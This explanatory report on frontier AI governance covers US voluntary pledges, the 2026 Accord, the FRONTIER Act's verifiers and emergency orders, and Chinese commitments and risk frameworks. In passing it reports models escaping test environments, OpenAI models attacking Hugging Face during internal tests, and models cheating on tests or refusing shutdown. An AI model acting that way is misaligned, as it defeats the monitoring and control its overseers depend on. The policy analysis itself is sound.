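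The New York State Senate's *S. 10456* (2026) would go further by directing the new office to set minimum standards for frameworks by 1 July 2028 to prevent "unreasonable levels of catastrophic risk". Alder could then no longer satisfy the law with a promise so weak that no model could break it. But the office would have to decide how much risk is unreasonable, which governments failed to agree on after Seoul.

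## White House pledges and bills in Congress

No federal statute requires a developer to write or follow a safety framework. Presidents of both parties have instead asked companies for voluntary commitments. Joe Biden's White House obtained eight commitments in 2023, and Donald Trump signed an accord with six companies in September 2026. Members of Congress want to make such measures mandatory, but they disagree about who should judge them and whether states may keep setting their own rules.

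### The eight commitments of 2023

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made the first commitments in July 2023. Eight more companies joined in September, including IBM and Nvidia, and Apple followed in July 2024. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, describe what the companies promised to do:

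1. test models through internal and external red-teaming, including for help with weapons and cyberattacks
2. share information about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get around safeguards with governments and other companies
3. protect unreleased model weights, including against insiders
4. reward outsiders who find and report vulnerabilities
5. help people recognise AI-generated audio and images, for example through watermarks
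6. report publicly on what models can do, their limitations and their safety
7. research risks to society, such as bias and loss of privacy
8. develop AI that helps with society's greatest challenges, such as climate change and the early detection of cancer

The White House presented the first two pledges as ways to ensure that products are safe before release, though neither specifies what a company must do if a test goes badly. Alder, the invented company, could test Alder-4, find that it can break into industrial networks, tell the government and still release the model without breaking either pledge. Thresholds and the promise to stop came only with the Seoul commitments a year later.

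The first group promised to apply the commitments to models more powerful than GPT-4, Claude 2 and any other model then available, so the commitments covered no model on the market when the companies signed. The White House changed the test for the September group to models more powerful than each company's own best model, which could include models well behind the frontier. The companies intended to keep the commitments until regulations on the same subjects came into force. Biden's executive order on AI did not outlast his presidency, but nobody withdrew the commitments.

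### How sixteen companies scored

Wang and colleagues divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators taken from the text. Three concern model weights: whether the company has security practices for them, runs a programme to detect insider threats, and limits access to staff who need it. The researchers searched, partly with the help of a language model, for documents each company had published by 31 December 2024. A company received a point for each indicator that its own documents showed it met. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator and agreed on about 76% of them. The whole team settled the rest.

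The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%), while Apple came last with 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for frontier AI safety, averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten. This gap does not show that membership raised scores, because some of the other ten hardly develop models of their own, so commitments about protecting model weights apply poorly to them.

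The companies did best on labelling AI-generated content, averaging 92%. However, half of them make no audio or visual models and mostly received these points automatically. The eight that do averaged 84%, which would still be the best result for any commitment.

Security for model weights was the weakest area. The study gives an average score of 17% in its abstract and 22.9% in its results section. The scores for individual companies support the lower figure. Eleven companies scored zero, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each met two of the three indicators. Amazon and Google scored lower than those three, so they must have met one each. That makes eight points out of a possible 48, or about 17%.

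Rewards for reporting vulnerabilities scored next lowest, at 34%. This is surprising, because a company that offers rewards has good reason to advertise them. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government, through agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute test their models. All sixteen companies reported their models' capabilities, which also helps them market the models.

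A zero in this study means that the researchers found no public evidence that the company kept its promise, not that the company broke it. Only the sixth commitment required companies to publish anything about their models, and a company with excellent security might sensibly choose not to disclose its measures. A low score for securing model weights is therefore weak evidence of poor security, though the companies that scored better did disclose something about their protections.

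The scoring is lenient in other ways. Meta received the point for protecting children because it works with child protection groups, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. A yes-or-no score also gives a large testing programme the same credit as a small one. The study cannot show what the pledge changed because it does not compare the companies' actions with what they would have done anyway. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments be more specific, suited to each company's role and publicly verifiable, for instance through a progress report after six months.

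### The Accord of September 2026

The second pledge followed a summer in which several companies' models broke out of their tests. On 29 September 2026, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. All but xAI had made the 2023 commitments. Amazon and Microsoft, which had signed in 2023, were not among the six.

The text is about a page long. According to the quotations in Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary*, it calls for "four layers of controls and audits":

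- **Internal controls.** The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as it wants, during training and after release. The controls cover cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats, and should prevent models from hacking into systems "in unintended ways".
- **An internal team.** These employees check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- **An external auditor or evaluator.** This outsider independently assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended".
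- **A board committee.** Independent directors receive reports from the internal team and the auditor, and make sure that the company acts on them.

For Alder, the first layer might be a program that monitors Alder-4 during training and alerts staff when the model tries to reach the internet. The internal team would check that staff receive the alerts and respond to them. The auditor would test the same system independently of the team. If Alder had ignored three alerts in August, the directors would ask why.

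The 2023 commitments mostly listed things companies should do, whereas the Accord is mostly about who checks that they do them. Wang and colleagues had found that the earlier pledge included no way to monitor the companies, and the Accord fills that gap. It also covers models in training, where some of the summer's incidents began. But it lacks several of the earlier promises, such as public reports on each model and rewards for outsiders who find flaws.

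The phrase "operating as intended" means the auditor only has to judge whether a control does what the company intends. If Alder's program monitors only one training run in ten and does so reliably, the auditor can report that the control works without considering the other nine. In the first section's terms, this is a compliance audit rather than an adequacy review. The Accord also sets no threshold and does not require a company to delay a model that fails.

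The National Law Review points out that the Accord also sets no qualifications or independence rules for auditors, no testing methods and no duty to publish the results. The company picks the auditor and pays for the audit, and no federal agency supervises compliance. Directors have no instructions on what to do if the auditor finds a serious problem. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the companies plan to develop standards and best practices at regular meetings, so they may fill some of these gaps themselves.

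According to Infosecurity Magazine, Trump called the Accord morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. Some supporters of light regulation like the approach. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) calls it "in many ways a positive step" that leaves other questions unanswered. The case for flexible rules, which may suit a fast-changing technology, does not explain why the results should stay private.

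On 3 December, the administration's AI task force met the companies and agreed on dates, which CNA (2026) lists:

| Date | What the companies agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form the internal team, hire the external auditor and announce a process for introducing the internal controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for the controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | "Aim" to have the board committee meet and review compliance |

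These dates make the Accord easier to check than the 2023 commitments, because outsiders can ask each company in January whether it has hired an auditor and who it is. But companies may hire their auditors a month before the standards exist, and the directors may first meet on the day the standards are due, when they will have little compliance to review. At that meeting, they can confirm that the company has hired the right people, but hardly that its controls work.

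### Deceptive claims and the FTC

A company that breaks a voluntary pledge may still violate consumer protection law. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive practices under Section 5 of the FTC Act. It has to show that a claim is likely to mislead reasonable customers and matters to their decisions, but not that the company meant to deceive anyone.

Suppose Alder signs the Accord and tells hospitals in February that an independent auditor is checking the controls on Alder-4. The claim is false because the auditor has signed a contract but never seen the system. Hospitals might choose a different supplier if they knew. Alder would struggle to argue that customers do not care about audits, because the Accord presents the controls as a way to give customers confidence.

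The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first deception of this kind. It can order the company to stop and to accept outside assessments for years, and a company that disobeys the order faces penalties. Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion in 2019 after the FTC accused it of violating a 2012 order about privacy. The FTC can therefore make a voluntary promise enforceable, but often only after the company has broken it.

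This power lets the FTC punish companies for deception, but not for unsafe practices alone. If Alder openly withdraws from the Accord, it does not deceive anyone who buys the model afterwards. If it truthfully says that an auditor checks its controls, the FTC has no case just because the controls are weak. The FTC would also struggle to show that a promise was deceptive if the company said only that it "will aim" to do something, because missing a goal does not prove that the company never had it. Precise public claims about the present, such as naming an auditor or reporting a completed test, create the most legal risk, so companies may make fewer of them, as they may under the state laws.

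The FTC's leadership also complicates enforcement. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is one of four officials who lead the Super Intelligence Force, the federal task force that Trump announced on 4 October, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Ferguson should know the companies' promises well, but a case against a signatory would embarrass the administration he serves. State attorneys general could also bring cases under state consumer protection laws, and investors in a listed company such as Anthropic may sue over false statements that affect its share price.

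### Agreements between competitors

The companies' plan to meet regularly and set standards creates a different legal risk. The Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, forbids competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. The law firm Crowell & Moring thinks the meetings may raise antitrust concerns and reports that plaintiffs have already sued AI companies for allegedly coordinating to "pace" development.

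The effect on competition depends largely on what the companies agree to do. If Alder and its competitor Birch adopt the same test of whether a model can break into industrial networks, each can still release its model at any time. Courts generally weigh the benefits of such a standard against any harm to competition. If Alder and Birch agree that neither will release a model before March, they restrict supply, and customers may have to wait longer or pay more. An agreement that no company will release a model until it passes the shared test falls between these two cases.

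A safety motive may not protect the companies. In 1978, the US Supreme Court considered an engineering society's rule that stopped its members from competing on price. The society argued that price competition would lead to poor work and endanger the public. The court rejected this defence because it amounted to a claim that competition itself was harmful. The case for pacing AI by agreement rests on a similar claim, that competition makes companies release models too early. Companies would have a better defence if they could show that a common test gives customers more reliable information and helps them choose.

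Officials cannot exempt an agreement from antitrust law simply by encouraging it, even if the president signs it, and private plaintiffs who win can collect three times their losses. Congress could grant an exemption, or it could impose the same test or waiting period on every developer, in which case Alder and Birch would be obeying a law and would need no agreement with each other. A company that wants to slow down together with its competitors therefore has a practical reason to support regulation.

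### The June order on access before release

Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 had already established what Mollenkamp of CQ-Roll Call calls "voluntary federal agency reviews", in which the government examines frontier models before companies release them. Crowell & Moring thinks concern about the models' cybersecurity risks prompted the order.

Under the order, a developer can give the government access to a new model shortly before its public release. The National Security Agency (NSA), which collects foreign intelligence and protects sensitive government systems, is to develop classified tests of advanced cyber capabilities. The Treasury is to set up a clearinghouse for AI cybersecurity, and the attorney general is to prioritize prosecuting cybercrime that involves AI.

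Access before release addresses one problem in the dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro, which the UK's institute received only after the public did. But the order concentrates on cyberattacks and national security, so it gives less guidance to a developer whose model might help someone make a biological weapon. Because the tests are classified, customers and rival developers will not know what they involved.

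The order also leaves unclear what happens after a worrying result. It creates no power to block a release, so in theory Alder could release Alder-4 the day after learning that it had failed. In practice, a company that depends on the government for contracts and export permissions may not feel free to ignore a failed test. The White House had cancelled a signing ceremony planned for 21 May after David Sacks, Trump's former adviser on AI, reportedly warned that voluntary review could become stricter. OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6 at the end of June suggests that his concern had some basis.

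### The tiers of the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act, the most detailed of the bills in Congress, would replace this mixture of pledges and informal pressure with legal duties. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in the House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. In June they had published a much broader 269-page draft, which they then divided into 11 bills.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) places more duties on larger companies. To enter either of the two higher tiers, a company must meet both financial conditions, which are calculated for the company and its affiliates combined over the previous 36 months. It then also has the duties of the tiers below.

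| Tier | Condition | Main added duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report when releasing a model; report critical safety incidents |
| Large frontier developer | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on developing AI | Publish and follow a safety framework; pay for an annual compliance audit; report catastrophic risks, including those from internal use |
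| Very large frontier developer | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on developing AI | Undergo a continuing adequacy review by a licensed verifier |

Suppose Alder has spent $3 billion on AI over three years but sold only $90 million of products. California, New York and Illinois would not require it to write a framework, because their threshold is $500 million in annual revenue. The FRONTIER Act would classify it as a large frontier developer, but would not if it had sold only $40 million, however capable its model was.

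The official in charge, a new under secretary of commerce for AI security, could raise the thresholds for computing, revenue and spending but not lower them. Raising them would make sense if training became more expensive and the law started to cover harmless models. But if better methods let a company train an equally dangerous model with less than 10²⁶ operations, the under secretary would have to ask Congress to change the law.

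Like California's Senate Bill 53, the bill would require a developer to write, implement and comply with its own framework. But the under secretary would also have to set minimum requirements for frameworks within 180 days of enactment, so a vague promise might no longer be enough for Alder to comply. The maximum penalty would be $1 million per violation per day, so a violation that lasted a month could cost about $30 million. As in California, a developer could still change its framework without permission if it published a justification within 30 days.

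The definitions are broader than California's in two ways that matter for cyberattacks. A catastrophic risk can include help with a "cyber weapon" that is not publicly available, even if criminals closely direct the model. Losing control of a frontier model or having its weights stolen counts as a critical safety incident, even if nobody gets hurt. OpenAI would probably have had to report the July attack on Hugging Face under this rule.

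### Private verifiers with a federal licence

The FRONTIER Act would go beyond compliance by requiring each of the largest companies to hire an "independent verification organisation" to judge whether its framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards reduce catastrophic risk enough. Verifiers would have access to unredacted records at any time, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026).

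To get a licence, a verifier would send the under secretary a plan describing its tests, its staff, and how it would keep up with new technology. It would also have to show that it is independent of the AI industry. The under secretary would decide whether the plan is good enough to ensure that the models the verifier assesses meet the legal standard.

Under that standard, safeguards are adequate if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the size and likelihood of each. Suppose a verifier expects Alder-4 to bring $30 billion in benefits and sees a 1% chance of a disaster that would cost $2 trillion. The expected harm is $20 billion, so the model passes. If the chance is really 2%, the expected harm is $40 billion, and the model fails.

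This is a rare attempt to define in law how much risk is acceptable, which the EU code leaves largely to companies. But no existing test can reliably distinguish a 1% chance of disaster from a 2% chance, so two honest verifiers could easily reach opposite conclusions about Alder-4. The standard also allows a more useful model to be more dangerous, and the people who benefit may not be the ones who are harmed.

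To discourage leniency, the bill would revoke a verifier's licence if a model it had approved turned out not to meet the standard, unless the verifier had identified the problem and recommended a sufficient correction that the developer failed to make. But verifiers, like auditors in Illinois, would also want to keep their clients, and a catastrophe that exposes a verifier's mistake may be rare or come too late. The US government's audit office would report to Congress every year on whether verifiers remain independent.

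Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that developed this verification model, argues that competing verifiers can improve their methods faster than a legislature can revise a rule. It also wants the government to be able to make companies close gaps early, "rather than only once a catastrophe is imminent". This criticism carries some weight because Fathom otherwise strongly supports the bill.

The bill does contain a power to stop a model in an emergency. A verifier that finds an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the secretary of commerce. The secretary could then suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use:

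- A provisional order could last up to 45 days. The company would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem first.
- A final order would need a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk and could last up to 90 days. The secretary could renew it only with a new finding.

The company could demand a quick hearing, where the secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. Violating an order would cost up to $10 million per violation per day, and a wilful violation would be a crime. No other federal official could restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. A company in OpenAI's position in June could cite this rule if officials asked it to hold back a model for that reason, though they could still use other grounds, such as export controls.

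The bill depends on a capable new office, and the LessWrong post *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* criticises it for doing little to set one up. The text supports this criticism. It mentions the under secretary in a definition, as someone the secretary of commerce appoints, and the sponsors' summary lists no section that establishes or funds the office. Yet the under secretary would have only 180 days to write the rules for frameworks, verifiers and modifications. If the office missed that deadline, the largest companies would have no licensed verifier to hire.

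### The NSA or Homeland Security as judge

Two other bills would give the main role to government agencies. Under the American AI Security Act, the NSA would judge companies' measures. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the Department of Homeland Security would judge them and would also have the power to shut a model down.

The NSA has skills that a private verifier would struggle to match. Its staff know how foreign governments break into protected systems, so they could judge whether Alder's security would stop a well-funded spy. They could also use classified information about real attackers, and they would not lose a client by failing a model. The June order already gives the agency some of this work on cyber capabilities.

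But the NSA works in secret, which makes it a poor judge for the public. If it passed Alder-4, outsiders could not see what it had tested or compare the result with Birch's. The agency also has an interest of its own, since a model that is good at finding flaws in foreign systems could help it collect intelligence. Its expertise is less obvious for other risks in the companies' frameworks, such as help with biological weapons or a model that deceives its developer, and it would probably need help with those from other agencies or from CAISI.

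Homeland Security is closer to the people an attack would harm, because it already works with the operators of power grids and water systems to protect those systems. It might notice within hours that attackers were using Alder-4 against several utilities. A shutdown power is most valuable in such a case, when people could die before a company acts.

Shutting down a widely used model could also cause harm. Hospitals and utilities may depend on Alder-4 for ordinary work, and officials under pressure might delay a shutdown because they fear the disruption, or order one too early to avoid blame. A shutdown order also cannot stop a stolen copy, so the power to issue one does not replace safeguards before release.

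The three approaches could be combined. A private verifier could do the routine work, the NSA could test for cyberattacks, and a single department could issue emergency orders. Congress would first have to choose the department, because the FRONTIER Act reserves the power to issue such orders for the secretary of commerce.

### Federal rules as a ceiling or a floor

A federal law can set a ceiling, which stops states from demanding more from companies than Congress does, or a floor, which lets states add stricter duties. When federal law displaces state law, lawyers call it preemption.

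Congress has twice refused to limit state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, and a second attempt to pass a ban through the annual defence bill also failed, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). The June draft by Obernolte and Trahan would have blocked state laws on the development of AI models for three years. Trade unions and consumer groups objected, and the House Democratic Commission on AI announced within hours that it opposed the draft, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

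The narrower FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new obligations on AI developers for transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing and verification, or incident reporting. States could still regulate how people use AI, protect children, set rules for their own purchases, and apply general laws. The sponsors' summary does not mention the three-year limit.

The word "new" is ambiguous. It could let California, New York and Illinois keep their existing laws but not add to them, but according to the summary, the clause is aimed at those existing laws. A court might have to decide whether Illinois could still enforce its audits, leaving companies with the uncertainty the sponsors want to remove.

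Supporters of a ceiling want companies to deal with one set of rules. In a statement from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, the Democratic co-sponsor Scott Peters argued for uniform standards instead of different rules in each of the fifty states. The argument is not yet strong, because one framework could probably satisfy all three main state laws on frontier AI. It may become stronger as more states legislate, since a duty that looks sensible in one state may contradict a duty in another. A single federal office could also attract experts that no state could afford alone.

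Opponents can point out that states have acted while Congress has not. New York is considering a bill that would require annual outside checks of large developers. A federal ceiling would stop it from passing that bill even if the under secretary's licensing system failed. Federal frameworks and audits would not become compulsory until at least a year after enactment, so if the ceiling applied immediately, companies might have fewer duties in the meantime than they do now. State whistleblower protections appear safer because they are not among the three areas.

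A floor avoids these problems but gives companies much less certainty. Alder would have to meet the federal rules and then check whether each state had added rules of its own. Trahan now seems to prefer a floor. According to Lau and colleagues, she is rewriting the FRONTIER Act so that it would override only state laws that are less strict. Her version would also expand incident reporting and require disclosures and audits when AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. Obernolte has not agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him.

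### Prospects before and after January 2027

LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists no action on the bill since 23 July, when the House referred it to its energy and science committees. But the science committee approved bills on other parts of the June draft. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reports that in September, Obernolte hoped for a November hearing and thought a combined package could reach a vote in December.

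The split between the sponsors makes this timetable hard to believe. Bills that Congress has not passed when its term ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and their supporters will have to reintroduce them. The outgoing Congress could still attach some provisions to a larger bill, but trying to pass preemption this way has failed before.

Democrats won both chambers in November, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to Lau and colleagues. The party will choose which bills get hearings, so Trahan's floor has a better chance than Obernolte's ceiling. More than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said that AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice, which gives members of both parties a reason to act. A new House caucus on AI safety and innovation has both Democratic and Republican leaders. But some incoming committee chairs are reportedly resisting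 a special panel on AI to protect their own powers.

The Democratic majority cannot pass a law alone. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, so at least four Republicans would have to join all 56 Democrats. Trump could then veto the bill. If every member voted, Democrats would need 31 Republican votes in the House and 11 in the Senate to override the veto. Trump has resisted new safety rules, so a bill without his support would be unlikely to become law before his term ends in January 2029.

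Developments in the states could make a compromise easier or harder. Democrats also gained full control of six more state governments, some of which may copy or extend the existing laws on frontier AI. Companies would then have more to gain from a federal ceiling and might accept stricter federal duties in return. But Democrats would have less reason to offer a ceiling, since their own state governments would be writing the stricter rules.

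Trump would find it harder to reject a bill that wrote only the Accord's four layers into law, because he signed the Accord, which says that "over time, it may make sense to codify these steps". Such a law could require companies to publish their audits and could punish those that hired no auditor. But unless Congress also set a standard for the companies' controls, auditors would still check only whether the controls work as the company intended.

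## Company commitments in China

China issued binding rules for public AI services, the Interim Measures for generative AI services, in July 2023. Seventeen companies, including the country's leading developers, signed the AI Safety Commitments in December 2024. Chinese developers therefore already answered to a regulator when they made their promises, unlike the American companies that made commitments at the White House in 2023. But Chinese regulators have concentrated on the content that chatbots produce, which leaves companies considerable freedom in how they handle the severe risks that safety frameworks address.

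### Registration and security assessment

Under the Interim Measures, a company that offers a chatbot or image generator to the public must register it with the government. Services that could influence public opinion also need a security assessment. *AI Safety in China*, a newsletter from the research group Concordia AI, counted 302 registered systems by the end of 2024, 238 of them registered that year. The newsletter compares registration to a licensing regime, which is the strongest of the five instruments in the first section.

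The tests cover content, discrimination and other domestic concerns. "Safety" has a broad meaning here. In a draft standard for training data, translated in CSET's *National Standard of the People's Republic of China*, it includes protection from physical harm and disinformation, but also censorship of content that criticises Communist Party rule. China issued the final standard in April 2025.

Suppose Alder, the invented company, wants to offer Alder-4 as a chatbot in China. Officials could keep it off the market if it gave the wrong answers about politics, but they might approve it without anyone testing whether it can hack into a water utility. The rules probably help a little against misuse, because a company that has to filter political content can use the same filter to block instructions for making a weapon. They do not apply to a model that a company develops but does not offer to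 the public, so they would not have covered the internal tests in which OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face.

Zhang Linghan, a law professor who studies AI governance, has said that China's frontier AI rules do not require regular red-teaming. She thinks the rules depend mainly on "the ethical conduct of frontier AI researchers and timely reporting to the government", according to *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*.

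### The AI Safety Commitments

China's AI Industry Alliance, a consortium guided by the industry ministry, organised the December 2024 commitments. The signatories include Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, Huawei, Tencent, Zhipu and ByteDance's cloud company, Volcano Engine. China Mobile and the facial recognition company Megvii also signed, so the commitments had to suit companies that do not build frontier models.

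The China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024) has six parts:

1. Appoint a leader responsible for AI safety, set up specialised teams, and manage risks throughout development and deployment.
2. Test models before each release or update, with the help of red-teaming experts.
3. Protect training data from tampering, and keep users' data private.
4. Monitor software and hardware, run regular penetration tests, and prepare for security incidents.
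5. Disclose safety measures, and explain what each model can do, where it is useful and what its limits are.
6. Study the risks of new applications such as agents and robots, and publish the findings.

Under the second commitment, companies should prioritize a large model's understanding, reasoning and decisions, and its performance in fields such as healthcare, finance and law. Alder could meet this commitment by checking that Alder-4 gives sound medical advice, without testing it on a replica network. The sixth commitment mentions "uncontrollable elements" as a subject for research, not as a reason to hold back a model.

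The table shows where the text differs from the Seoul commitments.

| Subject | Seoul, May 2024 | China, December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | Set thresholds for intolerable risk and explain them | Define "realistic safety risk baselines" |
| Stopping | Halt development or deployment in extreme cases | Nothing |
| Testing | Assess severe risks, taking account of outside tests as appropriate | Red-team every release or update; no list of severe risks |
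| Security | Protect unreleased model weights | Protect data, software and hardware; no mention of weights |
| Open-source models | Nothing specific | Adopt "appropriate safety measures" |
| Responsibility | Assign roles and resources | Name a leader and set up specialised teams |
| Disclosure | Publish a framework by February 2025 and explain the role of outsiders | Disclose safety measures; no deadline and no mention of outside assessors |

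The Chinese text makes stronger commitments than the Seoul text on who is responsible inside the company and on testing every update. A company could also treat its "baseline" as a threshold, but it does not have to publish the baseline or decide in advance what it will do if a model fails to meet it. If Alder-4 got into four of ten networks, the Seoul text would require Alder to compare the risk with its threshold and, in the extreme, to stop, while the Chinese text would let Alder decide what to do next.

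Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, finds some identical wording in the Chinese and Seoul commitments and thinks the Seoul commitments directly inspired the Chinese ones. He suggests that China left out red lines because the government wanted AI to help the economy and did not want to appear to overregulate it. The two sets of commitments do converge on testing and transparency, but the Chinese ones lack the thresholds and the promise to stop, which were the main achievement of Seoul.

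Singer hoped that more Chinese companies would sign the Seoul text before the Paris summit. MiniMax and 01.AI did so in February 2025 (MLex, 2025). They had also signed the Chinese commitments, and Zhipu has signed both. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent have signed only the Chinese commitments.

### Pressure from the state and reports from companies

The commitments set no penalty, but they have closer ties to the state than most voluntary commitments in the West do. The think tank that announced them, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), belongs to the industry ministry. Singer notes that recommendations and a pledge the same alliance issued in 2019 and 2020 later became the basis for Chinese rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. Companies that ignore the current commitments may therefore be legally required to follow them in a few years.

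Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, based on conversations around China's main AI conference, reports that Chinese authorities still focus on information security and content rather than catastrophic misuse. It adds that leading Chinese developers generally treat safety as compliance. If so, they will probably put most of their safety effort into whatever the regulator tests.

DeepSeek and other large signatories reportedly disclosed in July 2025, seven months after signing, how they had carried out the commitments. This was quicker than under the 2023 White House pledge, which had no reporting schedule, though the companies were describing their own work. *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* describes a second round of commitments that DeepSeek did not join. However, the document it describes may only have been the alliance's plan for future work, in which case DeepSeek's absence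 means little.

The alliance has since organised separate commitments on AI agent safety, which 13 companies signed, according to *AI Safety in China #26*. CAICT also began a new round of safety evaluations in 2026. The evaluations could show whether companies' reports are accurate if CAICT publishes results for individual models and tests for more than content safety.

### The official governance framework

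The Chinese government's fullest account of severe risks is in a guidance document, version 2.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework. TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, released it on 15 September 2025. Like the first version, it sets out principles, risks, technical measures and safety guidelines. According to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, the main changes are a finer classification of risks and new principles for grading them. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that version 2.0 also discusses catastrophic risks and open-source models in more depth.

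Disregarding this guidance is not illegal for a company. But TC260 also writes standards, and the Korean commentary *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고* in OhmyNews describes how the framework feeds into national standards, then into detailed rules for each industry, and finally into companies' own procedures.

TC260 replaced version 2.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework after a year. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) dates version 3.0 to 14 September 2026 and says that it keeps the same basic approach. According to OhmyNews, the new version has five grades of risk and discusses models that cheated in tests or refused to shut down. It also calls for each agent to have an identity and only the permissions it needs, to ask a person to approve risky actions, and to lose its credentials when its work ends. The framework lists threats to ideological security and counts foreign export controls as a safety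 risk because they can interrupt supplies.

Some rules on severe risks are starting to go beyond guidance. In April 2026, the industry ministry and nine other institutions issued measures requiring companies to set up AI ethics committees to review projects, according to *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*. In May, three government bodies named "operational loss of control" as a security risk of AI agents and told developers to get better at detecting, blocking and reversing improper behaviour. The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that China is also drafting a mandatory national standard for agent safety.

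| Chinese government measure | Legal force | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Interim Measures, 2023 | Binding | Mainly the content of public services |
| Ethics review measures, April 2026 | Binding | AI projects in general; the committee decides how closely to look at severe risks |
| Policy on agents, May 2026 | Government policy | Security, including loss of control |
| AI Safety Governance Framework, 2.0 and 3.0 | Guidance | Content and severe risks |
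| Standard for agent safety | Mandatory once finished | Safety of agents |

The Standard notes that China relies on security assessments and outside testing and, unlike Anthropic, has not proposed placing independent monitors inside companies. A mandatory standard could make that approach much stronger if it sets test results that agents must achieve. One incident points to the need for such a standard. According to researchers, Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, got around the controls of a test environment at the UK's AISI in August 2026.

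### The Shanghai framework

The Frontier AI Risk Management Framework is the Chinese document that most resembles a company's safety framework. Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute that builds models, wrote it with Concordia AI. They published the first version in July 2025 and version 2.0 a year later.

The framework has the thresholds that the AI Safety Commitments lack. "Red lines" are unacceptable outcomes, and "yellow lines" are early signs of danger that call for stronger safeguards. They cover cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, large-scale manipulation and loss of control. The results put a model in a green, yellow or red zone. A developer can release a green-zone model with standard precautions. A yellow-zone model needs better safeguards and specific authorisation, and a red-zone model calls for extraordinary measures, such as restrictions on development.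 For Alder, the yellow line might be three successful intrusions, and the red line might be the ability to shut down a defended utility without human help.

The laboratory has also applied its framework. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) tested a range of recent models and placed them all in the green and yellow zones. Concordia AI carried out the biological and chemical tests. A later edition, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), added 17 harder cyberattack scenarios and a method for finding and repairing flaws automatically. These reports let outsiders compare models, but the laboratory cannot require other developers to act on poor results.

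Many leading Chinese developers release their models' weights, which makes much of an ordinary safety framework ineffective. Alder, for example, could no longer monitor conversations with Alder-4 or check who was using it.

In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), a group that included staff of Concordia AI and Zhipu, adapt the Shanghai framework to open-weight models. They want developers to judge an open model by what a skilled team could make it do after further training, and therefore to set lower thresholds than they would for a closed model. Developers could release a green model in full. For a yellow model, the group suggests a staged or restricted release, and for a red one, no release until the developer has evaluated it again.

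Safeguards need to keep working when an attacker can modify the model, and most do not. Tse and colleagues cite research in which training on as few as ten unrelated examples defeated methods for making a model forget dangerous knowledge. Removing hazardous material from the data before training holds up better because later users cannot reactivate knowledge the model never learned, although they can still give it that information themselves.

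Two parts of this guidance are open to question. It lets the threshold depend on how well "the receiving society" can withstand harm, but people everywhere can download an open model, so a cautious developer would have to consider the least prepared country. The guidance also leaves out loss of control, citing no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse. But if an open model did behave dangerously on its own, its developer could not switch off every copy.

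Zhipu released GLM-5.3 in stages. In August 2026, citing the risk of misuse, it first let vetted security partners examine the model in controlled settings. It then widened access, and published the full weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. This shows that a developer of open models can delay publishing the weights, which cannot be undone. But the guidance of November 2026 advises developers in general, and Zhipu did not promise to release every future model this way.

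### Companies' own frameworks

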